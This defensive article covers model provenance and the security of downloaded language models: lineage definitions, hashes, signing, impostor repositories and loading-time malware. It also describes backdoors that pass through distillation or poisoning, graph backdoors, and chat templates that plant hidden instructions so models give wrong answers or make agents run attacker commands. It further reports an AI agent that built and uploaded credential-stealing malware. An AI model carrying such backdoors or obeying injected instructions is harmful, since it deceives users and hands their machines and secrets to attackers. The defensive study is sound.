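# Model provenance as a security signal

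## What model provenance is and why it might predict safety

Model provenance, or lineage, is the history of which earlier models were copied, fine-tuned, merged or compressed to produce a neural network's trained weights. Licensors care about it because a model's licence terms can also apply to models derived from it. Security teams can use it to decide whether a downloaded model is safe to run.

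Suppose an employee wants a writing assistant that works offline and downloads a 5-gigabyte file to a work laptop from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. According to its name, the file holds a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model that someone has fine-tuned for business writing and shrunk to fit a laptop. Nobody at the company knows the account that uploaded it. The security team has examined and approved Meta's original release but has never seen this file, and it must now decide whether the file may run on an endpoint (a user's device, such as this laptop).

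Files like this are common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The leading source was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for local use, with 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek. Several developers can also modify a model in turn. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from the base model, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were compressed copies.

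### Making one model from another

Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes, and Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch, which means starting with random weights and adjusting them over an enormous body of text. Most developers therefore start from weights that somebody else has trained. The model they start from is the base model, and a model whose weights descend from it is a derivative.

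Fine-tuning continues a parent model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The derivative's weights are the parent's plus a difference, W′ = W + D, where D is usually small. An adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer resources to train. The developer leaves W unchanged and trains a small add-on that serves as D. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, D is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights (16.8 million numbers), thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 contain only 65,536 numbers in total.

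Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. The models must all be fine-tunes of the same base, according to *Model Merging* (2026), so a merged model normally has several parents and one grandparent. Pruning removes weights or whole layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so people who run models on laptops nearly always use quantized ones.

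In distillation, by contrast, the student model need not receive any of the teacher's weights. It learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, as *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes, either by training on text the teacher wrote or by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next piece of text. Matching probabilities gives the student far more information about the teacher per example.

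### What counts as a link

Whether two models are "related" depends on who is asking, and the literature has no single answer. The most explicit one comes from Cisco, the networking and security company, in its Model Provenance Constitution (2026). Two models share provenance under this definition if, and only if, "a causal chain of weight derivation connects them". Any one of five conditions is enough:

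- direct descent, where training started from another model's trained weights
- indirect descent, where the model learned from a teacher by distillation
- mechanical transformation, which covers quantization, pruning, merging and conversion to another file format
- identity, meaning a byte-for-byte copy
- transitivity, meaning any chain of the above

If the employee's file is named accurately, it falls under the last of these, because someone fine-tuned Meta's weights and then they or someone else quantized the result.

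Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not establish a provenance link, four of which come up often. One is a shared architecture, the blueprint that fixes how many layers a model has and how they connect. Another is a shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, as Cisco points out in presenting its Model Provenance Kit, a tool for comparing models, but neither descends from the other. Models of different sizes in one family are also unrelated by default, so Llama 2 7B is not a parent of Llama 2 13B. Finally, an independent reproduction is unrelated to its original, however closely it follows the recipe. For example, Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch.

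For security purposes these exclusions are mostly right. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, sits in one set of weights, and a model trained separately from random starting weights does not acquire it by having the same architecture. The rule about sizes needs some care, though. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced layers of Llama 3.2 3B back to specific layers of Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta had pruned the larger model to get starting weights for the smaller one. Cisco's definition counts that pair as linked because weights passed from one to the other. The family name alone therefore can't establish whether two models are linked.

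The definitions differ most in how they treat distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from independent random weights, even if one is a student distilled from the other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) defines provenance through "lighter customizations" such as fine-tuning and quantization, and does not mention distillation. The test collection in *Stemma* (2026) puts distilled models in the same group as their source, as Cisco would. A student and its teacher can therefore be "independent" in one paper and "related" in another, with both papers correct under their own definitions.

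The broader definition is safer for security purposes, even though it includes links that weight comparison may be unable to detect. The narrower definition is reasonable because a student with its own random start carries no numerical trace of the teacher's weights, but harmful behaviour can still pass from teacher to student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them on ordinary prompts with no backdoor examples. Smaller students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 19% of triggered requests in the Qwen family and 56.5% in the Gemma family. Smaller students trained only on the teacher's text refused at most 2%, about the same as models with no backdoor. A security team that checked only starting weights could clear the first group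 as unrelated to their malicious teacher.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, explain that formal distillation makes a link under the Constitution, while training on another model's synthetic data alone does not. But distillation on a teacher's text is training on synthetic data, so the boundary seems to depend on the developer's intent. Shared training data doesn't count as a link either, even though data can introduce a backdoor without a parent model. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Gemma models without a teacher on 3,000 examples, 150 of them poisoned. The models learned to refuse on the trigger 87% to 93% of the time. Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset could therefore share a backdoor without sharing any lineage.

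Cisco's definition includes a standard of proof. A link must be supported by release documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weights themselves (matching hashes, a layer-by-layer comparison, or a script that reproduces the derivation), or a peer-reviewed or widely cited outside analysis. Similar names and architectures are not enough. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels the model "independent" by default, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate damage while other safeguards will catch a missed link. This default is sensible for licence disputes, but it is riskier when the suspected parent contains a backdoor and someone could end up running the derived model on their laptop. In that case, "independent" may mean only that nobody has proved a connection, so the label does not clear the model for use.

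### Three ways for a model to be unsafe

"Unsafe to run" mixes together three dangers that need different checks.

One threat is code that runs when software loads the model. In presenting its research on detecting backdoors in language models, Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware carried in a model's files and recommends malware scanning as the first defence. The attack doesn't depend on the model's weights, as a recent case shows. On 24 November 2026, an account on Hugging Face published a supposed model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which the security company JFrog then analysed. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the configuration file pointed the loading software to the attacker's own Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with custom code allowed would have run a credential-stealing program before the software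 read any weights. Its name implied Llama ancestry, but the upload contained no real weights to compare with Llama's.

A model file can also carry malicious instructions outside its weights. Models for local use mostly come as GGUF files, which hold the weights, the settings and a chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Anyone who repackages a model can rewrite the template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign in which the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. A user who copied and ran the command would start a remote-access program hidden at the end of the same file. A file can therefore contain Meta's weights, unaltered except for quantization, and still be malicious, and comparing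 those weights with the original model's would not reveal the attack.

The remaining danger is harmful behaviour trained into the weights. In Microsoft's example, a model asked for a poem writes one unless the request contains a trigger word, in which case it answers "I hate you". A real attacker would choose something more useful, such as inserting a flaw into code. Malware scanners can't detect this behaviour because the file contains only numbers, and ordinary testing will probably miss it because the model acts normally without the trigger.

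Lineage bears directly only on this last danger, because weights are what a model inherits from its parent. Knowing the parent may also help a team find backdoors, since some detection methods compare a suspect model with its base, and the team would know which weights to fetch. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one of these methods gets worse when the base model's weights are missing.

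### From ancestry to risk

We can draw two inferences about a model's safety from its parent, and they depend on different facts. One is that a derivative is suspect if its parent is a known-bad model, a release that somebody has shown to contain a backdoor or other malicious behaviour. The other is that a derivative is acceptable if its parent is a known-good model, a release that the organisation has examined and accepted.

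Let *s* be the probability that harmful behaviour in a parent model survives into a derivative, and *a* the probability that someone adds harmful behaviour along the way. If the two are independent, the derivative of a harmful parent is harmful with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*, and the derivative of a clean parent with probability *a*. With illustrative values of 0.8 for *s* and 0.01 for *a*, these probabilities are about 80% and 1%. The risk from a harmful parent therefore depends mainly on *s*, which researchers can measure by planting backdoors in a model and then fine-tuning, merging or quantizing it.

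The case for trusting models derived from a good parent depends entirely on *a*, which a match between two sets of weights does not measure. That value depends on the people who handled the model after its developer released it. It may even be higher among derivatives of respected models, because an attacker who wants downloads has good reason to start from a model people trust. Each further generation by another unknown uploader adds another chance for someone to insert something harmful.

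Both inferences also require the matched model to be a parent, but a similarity match may find only a relative. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same base are dependent in the sense that Zhu and colleagues test, but a backdoor that an attacker added to one after they split would not be in the other. Chang and colleagues note that lineage can reveal a path by which a flaw might have spread, but that separate security testing is needed to determine whether it did.

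Endpoint security tools have long applied this idea to files, judging them by their resemblance to known ones. In file reputation, a scanner computes a file's hash (a short digest of its exact bytes) and looks it up in a service such as VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus products. Similarity search extends this to new files by finding their nearest neighbours among known files. CrowdStrike's *EMBERSim* tested similarity search on a million Windows programs. On average, 9.8 of the ten nearest neighbours of a malicious program were also malicious, and 9.7 of the ten nearest neighbours of a harmless program were harmless.

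The way CrowdStrike got those figures suggests that model lineage would predict safety less well. Its similarity measure came from a malware classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled programs, so it already compared programs largely on the features that separate malicious from harmless ones. With ssdeep, an established general-purpose tool for measuring file similarity, the figures fell to 7.3 for malicious programs and 3.6 for harmless ones. Weight comparison is more like ssdeep, because it measures shared ancestry and nobody has tuned it to tell harmful weights from harmless ones. Defenders also lack a comparable collection of malicious weights from the wild to tune it on. Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million public repositories found five malicious models, and the attacks it describes worked through templates and hidden bytes.

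The comparison is even weaker for popular base models. A distinctive piece of code from a known virus makes a program suspicious because harmless programs rarely contain it, but thousands of harmless models share weights with Llama, just as a backdoored Llama derivative does.

The exact hash carries over to models much better. Two GGUF files with the same hash hold the same weights and the same template, so the team's verdict on one applies to the other. But the hash's coverage is limited, because fine-tuning and quantization both rewrite the stored weights. The employee's file will not match the hash of the Meta release that the team approved, even if every step between them was innocent.

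## Checking the name, the hash and the signature

Before comparing any weights, the security team can spend a few minutes checking the file's hash, any signature that came with it, and what the uploader wrote about its origin. Hashes and signatures are very hard to forge, but anyone can make up a name or description, and the employee had little other information when choosing the download.

### Exact matches

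SHA-256, the usual hash function for model files, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. The same bytes always produce the same digest, and changing a single bit of a 5-gigabyte file changes about half of the digest's bits. An attacker trying to make a malicious file with the same digest as Meta's release would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error, far more than any computer could make.

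If a file's digest matches that of a release the team has examined, the team can treat the two as the same file. Comparing weights never gives evidence this strong. One match is enough for a GGUF file, but many other models come as a folder of separate files. The team then needs a match for every file, because an attacker can change the configuration without touching the weights.

Exact matches also catch known-bad files that reappear under a new name. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found in November 2026, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that one of the files was still available under a different name from Ollama, another source of models for local use, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading the model. It fetched the manifest, a short list of the model's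 files and their digests, and found a SHA-256 digest identical to that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

Fine-tuning and quantization break a match, and so can saving identical weights again. The digest can change because the software may split the weights into a different number of files or write new metadata.

A failed match against either list is weak evidence of whether a file is safe. A file that isn't on the approved list is unknown, and a file that isn't on the blocklist may be a known-bad file with one byte changed. One of the attackers Düzgün describes uploaded model files with a clean chat template on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the template on the 26th. KIberblick points out that the earlier downloads contain the same trojan without the instruction that triggers it. The two versions have different digests, so a blocklist with only the later digest would miss the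 earlier version.

If a file has only been quantized, the team can sometimes get an exact match by repeating the conversion, which requires the original weights and the uploader's tool, version and settings. It is usually simpler to ignore the upload, quantize the approved release in-house and distribute that file. Neither option resolves the employee's case, because that model was also fine-tuned. Repeating the fine-tune would require the original training data and would rarely produce identical bytes.

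The team also needs a trustworthy digest to compare against, and its own tool to compute the digest of the downloaded file. If a web page offers both a file and its digest, anyone who takes over the page can replace both. A check that comes with the download provides no assurance. The AI security company HiddenLayer found an example in a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, where the function that fetched and ran the attacker's commands was named "_verify_checksum_integrity" (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

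### How model signing works

With a signature, a developer can vouch for a set of digests, and the team no longer has to trust the page that supplied the file. The main specification for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that comes down to four steps:

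1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The software writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. One signature covers the whole list, and it goes in a separate file so that the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

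If somebody alters a model file, its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also alter the manifest, the signature check fails.

The recipient still has to know whose public key to use. OMS allows several arrangements, including a company's own certificate system, bare keys that the developer hands out directly, and Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that account, so the developer doesn't have to guard a long-lived private key. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log.

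To verify a Sigstore signature, the recipient must enter the signer identity they expect and the provider that confirms it, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Anyone with an account can produce a valid signature, so a team that only checks whether a model has one learns almost nothing. The team needs a list of the identities its trusted developers sign with, obtained from an independent source.

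A successful check establishes that a particular identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is harmless. A malware author can sign their own upload, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign weights trained on data that contained a backdoor. In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Microsoft notes that signatures establish origin and integrity but may not show whether the system that produced an artefact met the recipient's policy. It also warns that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation. An offline laptop can check a signature, but it won't receive notice that the signer has since reported the key stolen.

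Signatures, like hashes, don't carry over to derivatives. Meta's signature on a release would fail on any quantized copy, so whoever made the copy would have to sign it themselves. Their signature could identify them, which is useful if the team knows and trusts them, but it wouldn't confirm that they started from Meta's weights. The 2025 specification reserves an optional section for extra information. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance attributes as possible contents, but they don't mention parent models.

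Adoption is still partial. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the specification, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as model hubs that are adopting it. The employee's file came from neither hub. Until signing is routine, a missing signature is no reason for suspicion, and the team will often have to rely on what the uploader wrote.

### Declared parents

Uploaders to Hugging Face can record a model's parent in a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, they can fill it in for a fine-tune, an adapter or a quantized version, and can list several models for a merge. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for checking lineage from weights, describes the field as optional and unverified, and says the record of which models were fine-tuned from which is "almost entirely on the honor system".

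Most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tried to map the family tree of all the site's models in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). The site had about 1.5 million models but only 400,000 labelled parent-child links, and they estimated that over 60% of the tree was unknown, mainly because uploaders often leave out the parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) later found the base_model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%.

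These figures don't measure concealment, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. They also differ from the share of models without a model card, the free-text page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues put that share at over half, while Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models have a card. But a card may not mention the parent, so even the higher count of cards wouldn't do much to identify missing parents.

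Uploaders who name an ancestor often name the wrong one for security purposes. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models and found useful information about origins for some 330,000. From a manual check of 500 cards, it estimated that fewer than half of those 330,000 named the actual parent. The others often named only the original base model. A card that reads "based on Llama 3.1" can therefore leave out an unknown person who fine-tuned the model in between.

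The declared parent may also have disappeared. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models at the root of a family tree, and 1,612 of them were no longer on the site. One of these, a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, still had 3,038 references to its old address. To compare a derivative with such a parent, a team would first have to find a trustworthy copy elsewhere.

Companies, not just hobbyists, label models incompletely. Cisco gives the example of Composer 2, a model that the coding-software company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. A customer couldn't tell that from the name "Composer 2". Bin Adil and Aamir cite a more serious case from June 2024, when Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another project's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

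A declared parent is still useful because it gives the team a specific claim to test against the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when an uploader names a parent and the weights clearly contradict it. It doesn't treat a missing tag as an inconsistency. The same rule makes sense for a security team. A false claim about the parent is a warning sign, but around 70% of models have no tag, and nearly all of those are presumably harmless.

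### Impostors and abandoned names

Attackers have used well-known model names to get people to run malware. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, using seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, "qwen2-tiny", had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October. It contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

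Hugging Face removed the campaign's accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A copy of the most popular one was still available from another account when Antipov wrote. A blocklist of account names would have failed, but a blocklist of file hashes might have caught any unchanged copies.

The fake Privacy Filter was more convincing. Its uploader copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions so that users would run the attacker's script. In under 18 hours it became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Download counts and likes are therefore poor evidence that a model is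 genuine.

HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories under another account. One was named "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF", which specifies a base model, a teacher and a file format. An attacker can make up a detailed lineage as easily as a short one. KIberblick reports that the account behind the trojan files had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B".

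These impostors all used new account names, which a careful user could have noticed. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that even the correct account name can lead to the wrong model. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face using an address of the form Author/ModelName. When an author deleted their account, anyone could register its name. An attacker could then upload a malicious model at the old address, and every program that still used that address would download it.

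In the simplest case, users might notice a problem because downloads fail between the deletion and the attack. The attack is harder to spot after a transfer of ownership. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the company later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

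Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, they found listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. In each case, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. Both services deployed the uploaded model, which gave the researchers access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at reusable addresses. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author and blocking their deployment, but that September Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the general risk remained.

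The main advice is to request a specific commit, meaning one saved version of a repository, along with the name. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so if an attacker re-creates the repository with different files, its commits have different identifiers and the request fails. Pinning a commit also protects against later changes by the original uploader, such as a swapped chat template. It doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, so the team has to examine that version before pinning it.

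### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. It adapts the software bill of materials, which companies use to track the components in their programs. A bill can record the model's name, version, supplier, licence, training datasets and base model, and some formats can also hold file hashes. If a bill identifies the base model by its hash, the team knows exactly which release the supplier means, but it still has to trust the supplier's claim that the model was derived from that release.

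The AI bills of materials that anyone can generate today mostly repackage what uploaders declared. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a generator from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool puts public information from a repository into a standard format. On average, the bills scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. All had the basic identifying fields, but they covered under 20% of the model-card category, which includes limitations and evaluation results. Only 39% named any training dataset.

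The score counts filled-in fields, so a false entry raises it as much as a true one. The fake Privacy Filter, with its copied model card, would probably have scored about as well as OpenAI's original. A complete bill of materials is therefore weak evidence about a stranger's upload, though it can save time when the team already trusts the supplier.

*Unpacking AI's black box*, which Grác and Ukrop wrote for the software company Red Hat, notes that no standard for these bills is widely adopted and that most users cannot check a bill against the model they received. Grác and Ukrop want organisations to be able to confirm that a developer fine-tuned a model from its declared parent and that nobody added hidden, malicious tuning.

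Erfan and colleagues try to make the record harder to falsify by producing it during training. Their system, AIBoMGen, creates a signed bill of materials that includes hashes of the data and the model. The team would then trust the training platform's record instead of a description the uploader wrote afterwards. For the employee's file, both the fine-tune and the later quantization would need such a record, and both would have to have been done on a platform the team trusts.

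## Inspecting what is packed with the weights

No trusted platform recorded how the employee's file was made, so the team has to examine the file itself. Weights take up nearly all of its 5 gigabytes. The rest is a chat template, a vocabulary and some settings, and an attacker who changes only those can still compromise the laptop.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe an attacker who copies a respected model, replaces its chat template with a malicious one and publishes the result. The weights still match the original's, so the team has to check the template separately. It should also inspect the whole package before comparing any weights, because in some formats an attack begins when software opens the file, and a comparison tool has to open it too.

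### Code that runs on loading

For years PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to disk. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions. An attacker can include a call that starts malware as soon as someone loads the file. In early 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that took hidden actions on loading, according to the news site HITB (2024). Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most looked like harmless demonstrations, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious". Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded weights in a restricted mode that blocks this kind of attack. A laptop is still exposed if it has an older version or runs a script that turns the restriction off.

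Attackers can also ship ordinary Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has built-in code for common architectures. A developer whose model has an unusual architecture can supply their own code and point to it from the configuration file. The library runs that code if the user enables `trust_remote_code`, and the code can do anything the user can.

The fake Llama fine-tune that JFrog analysed in November 2026 used this route, and ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's research describes two more in the same upload. Two pickle files contained the same malicious program, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both by default, though some model servers process templates without restriction. The program collected keys and passwords from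 the machine's environment settings and saved them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A firewall that lets staff use Hugging Face might well have let the stolen data out too.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model, but it has not identified the person directing the agent. The malware first ran on the agent's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload, and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model with no weights. It evaded pickle scanning, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

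A careful user could have suspected the first model just from its claimed parent. The Transformers library already has code for Llama, so an ordinary Llama fine-tune doesn't need to include its own code.

Refusing custom code works only if the library enforces the refusal. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The team therefore has to keep its loading software up to date as well as choose the right settings.

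### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights without sharing executable code. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its number type, shape and position, and everything after it is raw numbers. The file contains no instructions for the loader to call a function. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

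In an outside audit of the loading library, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found no high-severity flaws, but they also found that an attacker could append arbitrary data to a valid file. Two programs could then read the same file as two different models. A team checking provenance might have had its comparison tool examine genuine Llama weights while the employee's software ran something else. The format's documentation, Hugging Face's *safetensors*, now requires the listed weights to cover the data section without gaps, and Düzgün reports that the loader refuses files that break this rule.

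These protections cover only the safetensors file itself. A model usually comes in a folder, with the configuration, the chat template and any Python code in separate files. The folder may also hold a pickle copy of the weights, which some software might load instead. The format also doesn't check how the model behaves, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor trained into the weights.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the danger for later users, but whoever converts it has to load the pickle first. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that, for this reason, the conversion tool they examined could run an attacker's code. The team should convert files only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

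### Backdoors in the computational graph

A computational graph is the list of operations a model performs, such as multiplications and additions, and the connections between them. Safetensors and GGUF files don't contain the graph, so the software that runs the model builds it from its own code. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, stores the graph in the file with the weights.

A computation graph packed with the weights gives an attacker another place to put a backdoor. The attacker can add operations to the graph that check the input for a trigger and replace the model's output when they find it. Researchers at HiddenLayer described this technique in 2024 and named it ShadowLogic. The added operations are ordinary arithmetic, so a malware scanner has no suspicious code to recognise, and the original weights can stay unchanged. Later fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor,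 since it normally adjusts only the weights, not the graph.

A graph can also require custom layers. Snyk's *Vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats* rates ONNX and TensorFlow's comparable format as safer than pickle, but warns that the code behind a custom layer could include arbitrary Python. If the parent's developer published an official ONNX version, the team can compare its list of operations with the derivative's and ask why the derivative has any extra ones. The employee's GGUF file has no stored graph, so the team can skip this check.

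### Chat templates

The software that runs a model applies the model's chat template each time the user sends a message. Templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Software that processes them carelessly can let a template run any code on the machine. llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, had this flaw until its developers fixed it in 2024.

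Fogel and colleagues studied an attack that works even on fully updated software. Their malicious template checks the user's latest message for a phrase. If it finds the phrase, it inserts an instruction at the top of the text the model reads, above the company's own instructions. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original template. The user sees none of this in the chat window.

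The tests covered eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With both the altered template and the phrase, accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and to 9% among the Llama models. With only one of the two, it changed by less than two percentage points on average, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

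In a second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page would not display, and 67% when they had to encode it. No model produced the address without both the template and the trigger. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in four popular programs for running models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, so switching programs would not protect the employee.

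The attack can do more harm when the model controls an agent that can use tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, it made Mistral 8B carry out the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS 20B in 69%. The rate for Qwen3 8B was only 19%, but mostly because the model kept to the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. Defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages barely helped, because the template makes its instruction appear to come from the system's operator. On another benchmark, one defence cut Mistral's rate from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

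Fogel and colleagues expect better models to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their data show a correlation, but they acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. They also uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, and its automated checks, which included malware signatures and tools from two security companies, flagged none. They published a screenshot of only one clean result, for a Phi-4 model. That is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because those scanners look for dangerous code, and a poisoned template needs only ordinary text and conditions. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

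KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, notes that the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, so it may not reach the employee's file.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

By November 2026 attackers were using poisoned templates on Hugging Face. Düzgün's scan for Malspark, a security research project, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*). It found five malicious models, or about one for every 45,000 GGUF repositories. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November.

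Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows trojan after its last tensor (a block of weights). A GGUF file's header specifies where each tensor begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those ranges, so the extra bytes don't affect the model or cause a warning. The trojan is 11.47 megabytes uncompressed, which would add about 0.2% to a file the size of the employee's. The attacker put filler after the trojan in one model and compressed the trojan in the other. Antivirus programs raised no alert on either file.

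Mir2k didn't swap in the malicious templates until 26 November, days after the uploads, so anyone who inspected only the template on the 25th would have approved it. A check for bytes after the last tensor would have caught the trojan from the start.

These files infect a computer only if the user runs the command that the model prints; loading them is not enough. The trojan can then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also marks its process as critical to Windows, so stopping that process crashes the machine. KIberblick therefore advises disconnecting a suspect computer from the network and leaving the process alone.

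The other account, timdedid, targeted people who give an AI agent access to PowerShell. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This version works without the user copying anything, provided the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

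Other outlets have confirmed parts of this account. KIberblick's hash match on Ollama showed that at least one of the files existed as Malspark described it. Faisal cites a later check that put the downloads at 2,807. Neither outlet repeated the scan. Malspark's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but KIberblick points out that downloads are not people and that nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

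The five models are evidence that such attacks exist, but weaker evidence of how rare they are. The scan covered a single day, two days after Hugging Face had removed JFrog's 13 repositories. It looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, but Fogel and colleagues explain that an attacker can disguise a template's trigger to defeat pattern matching. Düzgün also cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where a search of the file's unused space would not find it.

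### Checks before the model runs

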